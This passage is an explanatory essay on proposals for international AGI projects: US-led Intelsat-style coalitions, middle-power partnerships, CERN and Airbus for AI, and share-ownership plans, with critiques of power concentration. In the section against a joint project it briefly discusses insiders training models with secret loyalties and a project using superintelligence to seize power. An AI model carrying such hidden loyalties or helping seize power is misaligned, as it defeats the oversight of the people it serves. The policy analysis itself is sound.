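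Sharing costs would make a giant project cheaper for the United States than building it alone. It would not save the country money compared with letting companies continue as they are, because private investors now pay for most of that work. If the run cost $3 trillion, the eight allied founders would owe about $500 billion between them. MacAskill wants to start soon partly because governments may find such sums politically impossible later.

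He argues that foreign researchers might not want to help one country dominate the world, and that some of the best American researchers might refuse to work for a purely national project. A shared project could recruit both groups and persuade them to accept strict security. He offers no evidence on how many people feel this way. The argument is most convincing against a secret government programme and weaker against the present arrangement, in which researchers already work for American companies. Researchers would also lose leverage as AI took over AI research, which is the period the project is meant to manage.

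Chip supply is a better reason for a coalition. The United States depends on ASML for chipmaking machines and on TSMC for manufacturing. An agreement could give the American-led project priority for chips, encourage suppliers to expand, and cut off countries that broke the rules. The larger the planned training run, the more the United States would need this help. However, the plan does not make Taiwan a founding member, even though Hadshar and MacAskill call TSMC currently irreplaceable. TSMC could promise chips without Taiwan being a founder, but Taiwan would then be giving up its strongest leverage for a lesser place in the project.

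MacAskill also lists extra checks on power as a benefit to the United States. These checks would benefit American citizens who fear their own government, and perhaps a Congress that distrusts the president. A president who expected to control AGI would be more likely to see them as a disadvantage.

### What allies could threaten

The allies could also apply pressure. Chip-producing countries could refuse to sell to the United States or threaten to supply China instead. Any ally could close its market to American AI or forbid its citizens to work on American projects. Allies could build a rival, or buy as many chips as possible and offer to use them only in a joint project. MacAskill even mentions cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and war.

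He admits that many of these threats are far outside what anyone would now expect, but argues that governments would act differently if they believed AGI was close and that they might lose all their power to whoever built it first. He adds that the threats might not need to be very credible, since the plan leaves the United States in charge of most decisions.

The most plausible threat is to withhold chips, but an embargo would stop only future deliveries and leave the United States with the compute it already has. Hadshar and MacAskill accept that allied leverage could disappear if the United States developed its own chip industry or acquired enough chips to build AGI. Allies that waited until they were sure AGI was coming might act too late. Any allies that made the threat would also be threatening the country that many of them rely on for defence, and supplying China would strengthen a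 government that they fear too.

MacAskill thinks a joint project is more likely if American leaders believe that an intelligence explosion is possible, because they and their allies would then accept far larger sacrifices. But he thinks American leaders probably will not believe this. If they did, they would have more reason to share the risk but also more reason to keep the benefits for themselves, and he does not explain why the first reason would outweigh the second.

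### How AGI differs from satellites

Hadshar and MacAskill concede that AGI differs from satellites in several ways. AGI could be worth vastly more, but they argue that this makes agreement easier, because even a small share would be enormous. This is true of money, which members can divide, but less true of power. A country with a tenth of the profits from AGI might be very rich but still unable to resist a country that controlled the system.

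AGI also has far greater military value than Intelsat's satellites had. Armed forces had their own classified satellites, so Intelsat could run a separate commercial service, although American arms-export rules still kept some technical information from it. Military and commercial uses are harder to separate in a general-purpose model, since the skills that help a company plan its deliveries also help an army. Hadshar and MacAskill reply that a small membership would reduce the problem, and suggest the Five Eyes as a possible limit. MacAskill's later plan has four founders outside that alliance, so this reply only partly applies to it. Hadshar and MacAskill also hope that AI could monitor how members use the models, but call this far from certain.

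A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a multinational project would struggle to keep its technology from spreading. A reply proposed strict security for contractors and members, and sharing much less technical information than Intelsat did. It also argued that countries inside the project would have less reason to build their own frontier models. Sharing less would help with security, but access to technology was one of the main things Europe got from Intelsat, so members of an AGI project would gain less by joining.

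The role of private companies is a harder problem. The American government developed much of the early satellite technology and controlled every American rocket, and in 1965 it forbade launches of communications satellites outside Intelsat. AI companies, by contrast, own almost all the chips and can train models without government facilities. Hadshar and MacAskill expect governments to become more involved because of the cost, military importance and dangers of AGI, but they say the timing is unclear.

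Their reply explains why governments might want to step in, but not how governments would deal with the companies already building frontier AI. Congress created COMSAT before AT&T had a commercial satellite service to lose. A government that set up Intelsat for AGI would have to tell several companies to stop their most valuable work, then hire perhaps one of them to continue it. Offering the companies shares in the project might help win their consent.

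The philosopher Nick Bostrom would build on private ownership instead. His *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes that people and governments around the world buy shares in the companies developing AGI, while the host government regulates the companies and promises not to seize them. He considers this more practical than an Intelsat for AGI, especially if AGI is close, because it roughly extends the present arrangement. Allies could start buying shares without waiting for a treaty. But the United States would still make the rules for American companies, and foreign shareholders would depend on its promise not to nationalise the companies.

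The United States depends on its allies more now than it did in 1964, when Intelsat was negotiated. Hadshar and MacAskill see this as a point in the plan's favour because both sides would have something to gain. They also acknowledge that the Intelsat talks went quickly partly because Europe was so weak. Allies have more bargaining power today and could get better terms, but the talks would probably take longer, so supporters cannot count on matching the speed of 1964.

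### Would a country with a growing lead renegotiate?

In 1964 both sides expected America's lead to shrink. Hadshar and MacAskill concede that if American dominance in AI grew over time, the United States might be less willing to give up later influence in exchange for early control. The problem is bigger than they suggest, because a growing lead would reverse both sides' incentives to make that bargain.

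Europe accepted poor terms in 1964 because it expected to be stronger at the next negotiation. The allies' position in AI may be strongest now, while the United States still needs their machines and factories. They therefore have reason to want permanent rules before they deliver the chips, while the United States has reason to delay those rules. An American government might well promise to renegotiate later, since it would give up little today by doing so. The allies would have to work out what could make a later government keep that promise.

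In 1971 the United States kept its word to Intelsat, which relied on other countries to run ground stations and send traffic, and which was meant to win their goodwill. A country with AGI might need its partners much less, and so have less reason to keep its promises. MacAskill's deadline adds to the risk, because the interim terms could last for five years after AGI, while he believes an intelligence explosion could bring very large advances within a year. The members might therefore build superintelligence and settle its most important uses before they discussed the permanent rules.

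He has a reason for interim terms besides speed. According to Forethought's summary of his related research, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government, and nobody should settle such a government's constitution in a hurry. But if the project did become that powerful, no one outside it could force the leading member to reopen the agreement.

The original bargain could still work if the United States was unsure of its lead. A government that feared China might overtake it, or that its own chip supply might fail, would have reason to offer allies a promise it expected to keep in return for their support. Allies could also ask to renegotiate on a set date before AGI, or for voting power to change automatically. Either would make agreement slower and less attractive to Washington, but the allies would be asking while they could still withhold chips.

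## The case for a project without the United States and China

Allies in an American-led coalition would have to trust the United States to keep sharing. In June 2026 it suspended access to Anthropic's latest models, as Davies reported in *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech* (2026). Reuters' *Europe frets about U.S. AI as tech world flocks to France* (2026) described the measure as tighter restrictions on foreign nationals. At the G7 summit days later, European leaders asked the United States to share its frontier models, and von der Leyen called this a "mutual interest", according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). In Paris the same week, French and German ministers said Europe should hurry to build its own technology.

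Some supporters of a joint project agree with the ministers. They want middle powers to build frontier models together, so that the United States and China do not control the only ones.

### A partnership of bridge powers

Popa-Fabre and colleagues argue in their November 2025 blueprint that a partnership of bridge powers can produce frontier models, and that these countries need such a partnership to protect their sovereignty, democratic values, economies and security. The blueprint's 29 authors include the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and K. VijayRaghavan, a former principal scientific adviser to the Indian government.

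They fear that if countries rely on foreign AI, a supplier or its government could exploit them by copying sensitive data, keeping the best models for itself, degrading the service or cutting it off. They worry especially about governments that run public services on foreign models, because a private firm can change suppliers but a citizen cannot choose another tax office. The American restrictions came seven months after they published this warning.

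Downloading an open model would protect a country from a sudden cut-off. Popa-Fabre and colleagues say in one passage that open models trail the best closed ones by three months, and in another by more than six. Many businesses could accept either delay. But licences can forbid important uses, as Meta's Llama licence did with most military ones. Popa-Fabre and colleagues also expect American and Chinese security agencies to press developers to stop releasing weights once the models become dangerous enough. A country that had relied on open models would then have no up-to-date model and few people who knew how to train one.

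### Five arguments that it could work

The partnership's main advantage would be shared training costs. Training a model costs the same however many people later use it, while running it costs more as the number of users grows. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter version of the blueprint on the OECD's AI site, compares training to writing a book and running a model to printing copies. Countries could pay for the training together and then each run the finished model at home.

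In October 2025 the six G7 countries other than the United States had little compute to pool. They had the equivalent of 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips between them, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States and 231,000 in China, according to data cited by Popa-Fabre and colleagues, who therefore count on Europe to build more. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, with 24,000 chips, was already running, and the EU planned five gigafactories with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Popa-Fabre and colleagues think this capacity would probably be enough to produce frontier models in the next few years, though members would have to invest much more to keep up. In December 2026 von der Leyen was still saying that the Commission wanted to promote seven large computing sites, according to ABC Color's *Europa se fija 5 proyectos de acelerón tecnológico* (2026).

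Most of the chips would come from American companies, so a project meant to end dependence on American models would start out dependent on American hardware, as Popa-Fabre and colleagues acknowledge in their notes. This dependence is milder in one respect, because a supplier can cut off access to a model overnight, while chips already in a European data centre keep working. But an American embargo would stop new deliveries, and the partnership would fall behind as its chips aged.

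The evidence on talent is weaker than it first appears. Popa-Fabre and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar either come from a country other than the United States and China or work in one. Someone born in France who has worked in California for twenty years counts towards the 87. Citation counts also favour influential older papers over recent experience of very large training runs, which companies seldom publish in detail. The figure doesn't show how many of these people would move. Popa-Fabre and colleagues hope that good salaries, enough compute and an ethical purpose would "call home" a large proportion of them. They also note that Meta appears to have struggled to reach the frontier, despite plenty of compute, partly because it lacked enough leading researchers. Meta could pay very high salaries, so a public project might also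 struggle to recruit enough of them, even with good pay.

Pooling data would help less, because most training data is already public. Members could share the cost of cleaning data and paying experts to label it, and could add records that governments and companies hold privately.

The fourth argument is that the partnership does not have to match American spending if it bets on methods that depend less on scale, such as new approaches to reasoning. Popa-Fabre and colleagues point to the Chinese company DeepSeek and to Mistral, both of which came close to the frontier for less money. Leicht disagrees in *The Moonshot*, arguing that a country seeking real independence has to compete "on what we know to work" and calling anything else "sovereignty theatre". Even if a new method succeeded, the leading firms could copy it and run it on far more chips, so the partnership would have to keep it secret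 to stay ahead for long.

Finally, Popa-Fabre and colleagues see an unmet demand for reliable AI. Companies in high-value industries want control over a system and confidence in it before they use it widely, and bridge powers could offer strong data-protection laws and dependable courts. The leading American firms want these customers too. A good legal reputation would help the partnership sell its models but would not make them work better, so the models themselves would also need to be more reliable than the American ones.

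The organisation would have a few core sites, fewer than it has members, so that leading researchers could work side by side. Other data centres would contribute remotely. Members could contribute money, compute, data or staff, and might receive licences in proportion. Governments would oversee an appointed leadership that was free to act quickly. The founding members would decide most other questions, including whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them.

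Popa-Fabre and colleagues add that even an unsuccessful attempt would leave Europe and its partners with skilled people, good datasets and data centres. But they say that only models competitive with the frontier would reduce the dangers of dependency and weakness. By that reasoning, a project that fell well short of the frontier might be good industrial policy but would not reduce those dangers.

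### A European laboratory

*Building CERN for AI* (2025) gives many of the details. It is by Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels think tank behind the European version of a CERN for AI. The laboratory would spend about €25 billion of its €30–35 billion budget on data centres.

The laboratory would run most of its less sensitive research on the model of ARPA, the American defence research agency, which gives individual programme directors money and wide freedom to pursue one ambitious goal. A director would spend three months refining and defending a plan, then five to seven years carrying it out with universities and companies across Europe. In-house teams, often in secure buildings, would handle research that could help attackers, as well as projects that need people to work closely together for years, such as training the largest models.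 At least a quarter of the compute and staff spending would go to foundational research, such as work on what happens inside AI models, so that quicker commercial projects don't crowd it out.

Every member would like some of the money spent at home, but a secure central laboratory can be in only one place. The outside programmes would also deal with this political problem by giving the other members a share of the spending.

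A Member Representative Board of political appointees would control the laboratory. Each country's voting power would depend partly on its investment, and a representative of the European Commission might break ties. The board would appoint the executive director, admit new members and approve major decisions to scale up or release models, but would stay out of daily management. Petropoulos and colleagues want politicians on the board because they expect governments to seek influence over AI in any case and would rather governments did so openly.

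Two boards of independent experts would advise the politicians. The Mission Alignment Board would check that the laboratory was keeping to its purpose, publish part of its findings, and plan how oversight should tighten as the models grew more powerful. The Scaling and Deployment Board would recommend whether to build and release larger models, and would audit safety and security. The member governments could overrule these experts and release a model that the experts considered dangerous.

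Britain, Switzerland and Canada would be founding members alongside the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area. Full members would pay more, vote and have access to the most sensitive work, while partial members would be limited to less sensitive research and products. Decisions such as expansion could require a supermajority of both the founders and the full membership. A country that leaked technology or deliberately obstructed the laboratory could lose its votes and access, and eventually its membership.

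Petropoulos and colleagues would set the laboratory up as a Joint Undertaking, a research body the EU can create under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The Good Lobby, a non-profit organisation, compared six existing institutions for them and found this form the most suitable. A Joint Undertaking can take public and private money, set its own pay, pursue commercial work and include countries outside the EU. Those countries join by associating with EU research programmes, so Britain, Switzerland and Canada would depend on separate agreements with the EU to take part in a project they had helped to found.

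Speed is the main attraction. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking responsible for the EU's supercomputers, began work ten months after the Commission proposed it, compared with almost five years for CERN. But EuroHPC had only 36 staff at the end of 2023 and told auditors that it had trouble recruiting specialists. A laboratory competing with American companies for some of the best-paid researchers would find recruitment much harder. Petropoulos and colleagues say such a laboratory would need to avoid the hiring restrictions that EuroHPC imposed on itself.

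Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Airbus for AI*, doubt that a research body of this kind could compete. They list "CERN for AI proposals" among the consortia that have the wrong incentives for making products and too little access to capital. They would rather build a company, with Airbus as the precedent.

### How Airbus worked

In the 1960s, European companies made good airliners but sold few. Britain built 117 Tridents, while Boeing built more than 1,800 of the rival 727. No European country had a large enough home market to spread the cost of developing a plane over as many sales. In 1967, Britain, France and West Germany agreed to jointly develop the A300, a large short-range airliner. The British government doubted that the A300 would sell and withdrew in 1969, but the British company Hawker Siddeley stayed to make the wings.

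Airbus Industrie was formed in December 1970 as a *groupement d'intérêt économique*, a French legal form that lets companies run a common business while keeping their own factories and accounts. National aircraft companies, some of them government-owned, held the shares.

| Year | Aérospatiale (France) | Deutsche Airbus (West Germany) | CASA (Spain) | British Aerospace (Britain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
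| 1970 | 50% | 50% | – | – |
| 1971 | 47.9% | 47.9% | 4.2% | – |
| 1979 | 37.9% | 37.9% | 4.2% | 20% |

Each country specialised. According to Tan and colleagues, France handled avionics and final assembly, Germany fuselages, Britain wings and Spain tail sections. The partners did not try to make everything themselves, and the A300 first flew with American engines.

Governments paid for much of the development through launch aid, which their national companies repaid through a levy on each plane sold. If a plane sold badly, the government bore much of the loss. The United States objected that no commercial lender would offer such terms. A 1992 agreement limited direct government support to 33% of a new plane's development costs, but the dispute continued. In 2019 the World Trade Organization (WTO) authorised American tariffs on up to $7.5 billion of European goods a year. The WTO later authorised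 European tariffs over American support for Boeing.

Airbus took a long time to succeed commercially. Its A300 entered service in 1974, but from the end of 1975 the company went more than a year without a sale. The breakthrough came in 1978, when the American airline Eastern ordered 23 planes after trying out four. Airbus first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003, 33 years after the consortium began. Governments had to keep paying through years when a private investor might well have given up.

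Work-sharing helped keep the governments paying, because each could point to jobs at home. It also made Airbus less efficient. The partners owned the consortium but also sold it parts, so each could gain by charging more for its own parts while the others shared the cost. The partners kept separate accounts, so Airbus's managers could not see what a plane really cost to build. Special transport planes carried wings and fuselage sections between countries. Moving work to a cheaper factory meant taking it from a partner.

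The partners replaced the consortium with a single company in 2001. The French, German and Spanish companies had merged into EADS the year before, and EADS took 80% of the new Airbus, with the British company BAE Systems holding the other 20%. One management now controlled the factories and could see their costs. But national divisions survived the merger. In 2006, wiring made in Hamburg did not fit the A380, a very large airliner assembled in Toulouse, partly because engineers at the two sites used different versions of the same design software. The A380 arrived almost two years late, and EADS expected the delays to cost it €4.8 billion in profit by 2010.

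Tan and colleagues say that the division of labour contributed to efficiency. Specialisation did help, since British engineers became very good at wings. But separate ownership of the factories reduced efficiency, and the partners took three decades to end that arrangement.

### An Airbus for AI

Tan and colleagues propose a Public AI Company that would combine the efforts of countries such as Canada, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Switzerland. Each country would take part through at least one national organisation, which could be a private company such as Mistral or a public laboratory. The organisations would together train the large base models, share compute and sell through a common service. Each organisation would then adapt the models to its country's language and laws and run them in local data centres, much as national airlines operate planes bought from Airbus.

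Proponents of a project without the United States and China say the main lesson from Airbus is to make something people want to buy. National laboratories in several countries have trained models that hardly anyone uses. Even Mistral, with French government support, had less than 4% of the French chatbot market in July 2025, according to figures they cite. They want managers to make decisions on commercial grounds, and governments to invest and promise to use the models in public services. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* suggests that middle powers open their public contracts to one another's companies, which would give the project far more customers than one country could.

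They have also learned from the cost of work-sharing. They reject permanent national quotas and want the company to start with four laboratories instead of twenty, with a plan to close it if it does not deliver. An AI company has less to gain from splitting production than an aircraft maker, whose factories can each build different parts, because the main training run of a model is a single enormous computation. Countries could more easily specialise in separate stages, such as training, testing or adapting the model.

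The proposal published by Public AI (2025) estimates that a ten-person team could use existing open models to produce a first product in three months, with about $150,000 of computing time. This would test whether the partners could work together and find customers, but it would not show that they could train a frontier model. Public AI says it is incubating the idea and talking to policymakers and national laboratories.

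Launch aid is harder to copy. Airbus repaid its loans from sales, but an op-ed in the Taipei Times (2025) calls for an "Airbus for AI" that would give its base models away. Governments would have to pay for training permanently, as they do for roads, or recover the money from services built on the models. Airbus could also sell one design for decades, while a frontier model may be out of date within a year.

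### What exists at the end of 2026

The Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which has involved the EUROPA consortium since June 2026, is the EU's most direct attempt to get a European frontier model built. In a challenge of this kind, the EU uses public money to support a team that someone else runs. This does not by itself give member states shares or votes in a common laboratory. The consortium has also had very little time to catch up with the frontier. Earlier in 2026, the Commission was still recruiting an expert forum to map existing frontier work in the EU, according to its *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration*.

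Holger Hoos, who co-wrote the blueprint, and Morten Irgens, who co-founded a European network of AI laboratories with him, argue that the EU's programme is not a CERN for AI. CERN has its own staff, machines and research programme on a shared site, while the EU pays for data centres and research teams in many places. Petropoulos and colleagues similarly argue that the EU's AI Factories serve start-ups and academics but lack the scale, concentration and research strategy for frontier work. The name matters because governments that think they already have a CERN for AI are less likely to pay for one.

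Project Tapestry spreads control more widely. The AI Alliance, an association of companies and research institutions that IBM and Meta launched in 2023, brought about 30 people to Paris in May 2026 to plan it. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* describes a design in which every participant would receive a copy of a shared base model and train it further on its own data. Participants would send back the changes to the weights, but not the data, and reviewers would decide which changes to add to the shared model. Other plans give members votes, but Tapestry would give each participant physical control of its copy, which nobody could take away whatever happened to the rest of the project.

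Project Tapestry is still far from the frontier. Participants will start with an existing open model and move to their own base models once they have enough compute and data, according to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*. The organisers want distributed ownership, according to the AI Alliance's *Frontier · Sovereign AI*, but in May they had not settled the project's funding, governance or legal form. BharatGen, a publicly funded Indian effort to build models, has since agreed to anchor the project and help lead the work on distributed training. The AI Alliance reported completing a first milestone in September. Tapestry does not exclude the United States or China. IBM staff organise much of it, and people from Nvidia, an American national laboratory and the Chinese GLM model team took part in the planning workshop.

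The largest promises came in Paris on 2 December 2026, when Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens signed a declaration committing them to joint AI projects. The leaders of France, the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden, Finland and Croatia also signed it, according to the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare. The declaration followed a Franco-Dutch meeting in September, which the Government of the Netherlands' *Franco-Dutch tech dialogue* (2026) had called a step towards a broader European effort. Mistral and ASML are to develop computing capacity for frontier models, and four of the companies are to create chip design centres, as Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026) reported. Other projects would use AI to design cars and aircraft.

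These are company projects with government backing. The six governments promised easier access to capital, helpful regulation and stronger links between European suppliers and customers, but they did not found a common organisation with shares and votes. The Commission is working on a European fund, reported by ABC Color to be €50 billion, that could buy stakes in AI and chip companies. The EU could use such a fund to own part of a frontier developer without individual countries having any say in how the developer trained or released its models. The companies still have to build the computing capacity on which the new models would run.

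### Dispersing power or adding a racer

Popa-Fabre and colleagues expect a partnership to disperse power in two ways. It would give other countries another source of frontier AI, so neither the United States nor China could set the terms alone. Members with different interests would also find it hard to agree to withhold the technology from everyone else, whereas a single state can withhold it fairly easily.

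But such a project would also add another frontier developer to the race that supporters of a worldwide project want to end, and any agreement to pause would need one more party's consent. Some supporters of a project without the two countries clearly want to compete. Popa-Fabre and colleagues write of tracking or even surpassing the frontier and of stronger military capabilities, and Macron said in Paris that Europe could win the race and wanted to. Tech Policy Press' *At the Sovereignty Summit, Europe Put Startups on Stage* criticised an earlier Franco-German plan for frontier AI, arguing that Europe was adopting a false American picture of AI as a cold war with one winner.

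A partnership a year behind the leading American and Chinese developers would give its members a model that no foreign government could withdraw. It would put little pressure on those developers to move faster, but it would also leave them in sole control of the most capable systems. If the partnership caught up, it would end that control and give them a new reason to hurry.

Popa-Fabre and colleagues hope instead for a "race-to-the-top", in which a responsible project attracts the best researchers and other developers become more careful to keep their own. Earlier attempts are discouraging. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they did not want Google to control advanced AI, and several OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic because they wanted to put more emphasis on safety. Both companies became leading competitors. A public project would have the advantage of not needing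 to please investors. According to Tan and colleagues, Sam Altman of OpenAI said in 2021 that the company had looked for public funding before turning to private money, but had found no interest. However, governments also have rivalries, which are no easier to set aside than commercial ones.

The members could reduce the danger by promising from the start to stop at a certain level of capability if the United States and China did the same. The laboratory that Petropoulos and colleagues propose would suit this promise, because its political board would have to approve major increases in scale and its rules would tighten at levels of capability set in advance. But the United States and China would have little reason to stop in return unless the partnership were able to build the next model, so its members would first have to compete with them.

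## The case against a joint project

Any coalition strong enough to make other developers stop would be hard for anyone else to restrain, and some critics think this danger outweighs the benefits of a joint project. Others think governments could get most of what they want sooner and more cheaply by buying shares in AI companies, by agreeing on limits and sending inspectors to verify them, or by trading for access to American models.

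### Fewer rivals, fewer checks

AI companies currently act as a check on one another. Their engineers have the skill to recognise a dangerous shortcut at a rival, and their employer gains by exposing it. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that merging the developers would remove this check. The paper discusses a single project tied closely to the US government, but most of its reasoning also applies to one owned by several states.

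The merged project would have all the chips and researchers now split among rival companies. Competition pushes those companies to sell better models sooner and at lower prices, but a monopoly could keep its best systems for itself. The project would probably also grow closer to the government, because a president has time to personally supervise one project but not five.

Forethought worries that a joint project would make a coup easier. Someone inside the project might train its models to have a secret loyalty, a hidden tendency to serve one person, and few outsiders would have the expertise to find it. Someone who captured the only project would also face no comparable AI in the West, whereas someone who captured one of several companies would still face the other companies' models.

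Rules could limit the project's power, for example by requiring it to let many companies adapt and sell its models, or by forbidding it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Forethought doubts that such rules would last, since a project with enormous power could simply ignore them. Competition is harder to ignore, because a company that stops serving its customers loses them to rivals.

The benefits of merging are also uncertain. Merging would end the race between Western companies, but regulation might slow that race anyway, and companies sometimes compete to look safer than their rivals. Pooling chips could give the United States a longer lead over China and more time to pause. But China might merge its own developers in response, and an American government that had justified the merger as necessary to beat China would find it hard to pause. A single project's weights might be easier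 to guard, as MacAskill expects, but thieves would try harder to steal them.

Forethought's best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, though it calls the question very unclear. It thinks the choice between one project and several matters less than whether governments design either arrangement well. With several projects, for example, developers might need a central body's approval to train any significantly more capable model. The leading developer might also have to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute (compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms) of its best one. Selling these weights would stop the leader from getting too far ahead without ending competition.

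Forethought's conclusion depends partly on its estimate that uncontrolled AI has less than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, which it says is lower than many people's. Someone who puts the chance at 50% might accept a much higher risk of dictatorship if it meant the developer was in a position to pause.

### Would coalition members restrain one another?

Supporters of a joint project reply that the participating governments would still be rivals within it, and each would demand safeguards against the others. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) makes this argument but concedes that a coalition would face fewer outside checks than a company or a single country.

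One argument against a joint project is that it might be harder to stop from seizing power than a company or a national project. If AGI led quickly to superintelligence, the project's board would decide whom the AI obeyed and might soon be able to disarm every army. A company that tried this would be the easiest to stop, because its government has far more force and could take it over. A national project would have no government above it, but other countries could threaten war or withhold parts for making chips until it shared the AI's weights. A coalition might include the strongest armies and the whole chip supply chain, so few countries outside it could make such threats.

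In a footnote to *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) give a simple model of the checks inside a coalition. They suppose that a democracy has a 20% chance at any time of having a leader who would try to turn the project into an autocracy. If *n* countries would have to work together to do it, the chance that all of them have such leaders is 0.2 to the power *n*, which is 20% for one country, 4% for two and 0.16% for four.

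In this formula, *n* is the number of governments a plotter needs, which can be much smaller than the number of members. If the largest member can outvote the others, or controls the data centres and can ignore the vote, its leader needs nobody else. The risk is then 20% no matter how many allies join. The risk also grows with time. If the dominant member had three successive leaders while the project held this power, each with a 20% chance of being dangerous, the chance of at least one dangerous leader would be 49%.

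The model also assumes that each country's risk is independent of the others'. A commenter on the note points out that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their opponents at home, so one political movement might win in several countries. Suppose each country's risk is 50% during shared bad periods, which make up a quarter of the time, and 10% otherwise. The average is still 20%, but the chance that four leaders are all dangerous at once rises to about 1.6%, ten times the original figure. That is still far below 20%, so domination by one member weakens the reply much more than a shared political trend does.

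MacAskill's plan for an American-led coalition is vulnerable to this problem because the United States would control most decisions. The allies could still insist on safeguards before joining, such as the right to examine the models for secret loyalties. Those safeguards would help only while the allies could verify compliance and respond to violations, for example by withholding chips.

Whether a coalition dominated by the United States is worth having depends on the alternative. If the United States would otherwise merge its companies into a national project, adding allies might reduce the risk and is unlikely to increase it. If the alternative is several competing companies, the coalition would remove their checks on one another and put little in their place.

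Forethought's two papers differ on which alternative is more likely. The 2024 paper argues that a merger is not inevitable. Rising costs favour fewer projects, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, a second developer can still cover its costs, and governments can contract with several companies, as they do in defence. The 2026 note predicts that if a private company were about to become a de facto world government, its government would step in, probably in haste and without allies. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge in another footnote that encouraging governments to lead could concentrate power, because governments face fewer checks than companies.

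### Buying shares instead

Bostrom's plan for worldwide share ownership, open global investment, comes in several versions. In the fullest version, a single American company would sell its shares on a stock exchange. Even US rivals such as China could buy them, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Governments would help the company build a lead by subsidizing it and restricting its competitors' access to chips, and an exemption from competition law would let it buy those competitors. The US government could still halt development it considered unsafe.

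Bostrom also describes a version with several competing companies, which is closer to the present situation, and does not choose between it and the version with one company. The one-company version would raise Forethought's concern about concentrated power again, but it would divide control between the company and the government, and each could block the other.

Besides being quick to start, the plan would let private investors provide most of the money. The danger is that Washington might seize the company once it became extremely valuable. Bostrom suggests several defences:

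- American leaders would ideally write their promise not to seize the company into laws and treaties, and would rule out punitive taxes as well.
- Holding companies abroad would own some of its intellectual property, an arrangement that oil and mining firms use in unstable countries.
- The company would keep some data centres and copies of the weights abroad, so that a seizure in the United States would miss them.
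- Influential people in many countries, including American politicians, would own shares and so have a reason to oppose a seizure.
- Other countries would hold keys to a remote switch. Nine countries might each send regular coded messages to the American data centres, which would run as long as at least four messages arrived. No country could shut them down alone, but any six could do so together.

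Letting politicians own shares could backfire. They would have a reason to protect the company, but they would also lose money if they halted a dangerous training run.

Bostrom trusts American property law more than international agreements. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that their countries would keep cooperating fully on atomic energy after the war. Two years later Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off from technology it had helped to develop. A later act of Congress can override even a ratified treaty. But the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes property, and foreign owners can sue.

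However, compensation would not give shareholders back their say over AGI. Bostrom himself cites the Black Hills of South Dakota, which an 1868 treaty guaranteed to the Sioux. The United States seized the land less than ten years later, after prospectors found gold there. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux about $100 million under the Fifth Amendment. They have refused the money, now worth about $2 billion with interest, because they want the land. Similarly, an investor who bought shares for profit might accept a payment, but a government that bought them to influence AGI would still have lost that influence.

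### What foreign shareholders' votes would be worth

Even without a seizure, foreign shareholders might have little influence. Bostrom's illustration has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the first class, but only citizens of countries that accepted common rules for responsible AI could hold the other two, and the third might go to founders and other key parties. If the company issued 990 shares of the first class and 10 of the third, the first-class shareholders would own 99% of the company and cast 9% of the votes.

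A real company has now made a similar choice. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it created five classes and offered only one of them for sale, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported. Holders of that class would together have 49.9% of the votes on general matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A single special share gives the seven founders the other 50.1%. A trust that is meant to protect the company's public mission elects most of the board. Shares intended for strategic business partners carry no general vote at all, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

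A government that bought a fifth of the public shares would therefore have about 10% of the general votes and no say in electing most of the directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* gave an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, so a fifth of the company would cost roughly $300 billion. Anthropic reasonably wants to protect its mission from investor pressure, but the same rules would also protect it from foreign governments worried about safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule even the trust. A company that can raise enough money without giving up control has no need to sell it.

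The US government's Committee on Foreign Investment can also block a large foreign stake, or approve it on condition that the investor accepts fewer votes and less information. Under Bostrom's plan, the US government would relax such restrictions. One government can do that faster than many can agree on a treaty, but it can also reverse the change on its own.

Bostrom argues that share ownership would at least be fairer than an American national project. He estimates a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything), of 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership and 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else. A joint project would close this gap, because the nine founding countries in MacAskill's plan have about 9% of the world's people, and equal stakes for all their citizens would give a coefficient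 of about 0.91.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, objects that the plan would reward founders and early investors for making a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom replies that governments could tax very large fortunes more heavily without abandoning the plan, but he thinks it might be wrong to punish people for following existing incentives. Other critics say the plan does nothing to bring about a pause. Bostrom agrees that a pause would need a different proposal, according to *open global investment comparisons and critique*, a summary on LessWrong.

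Share ownership would therefore spread AGI's profits much better than it would spread control over AGI. It would also do little about the race with China. Bostrom concedes that China might be more willing to close its own AGI programmes in favour of a project run jointly by governments than in favour of an American company, though he thinks either outcome is very unlikely at present. Allies could still buy shares while negotiating a joint project.

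### Red lines and inspectors

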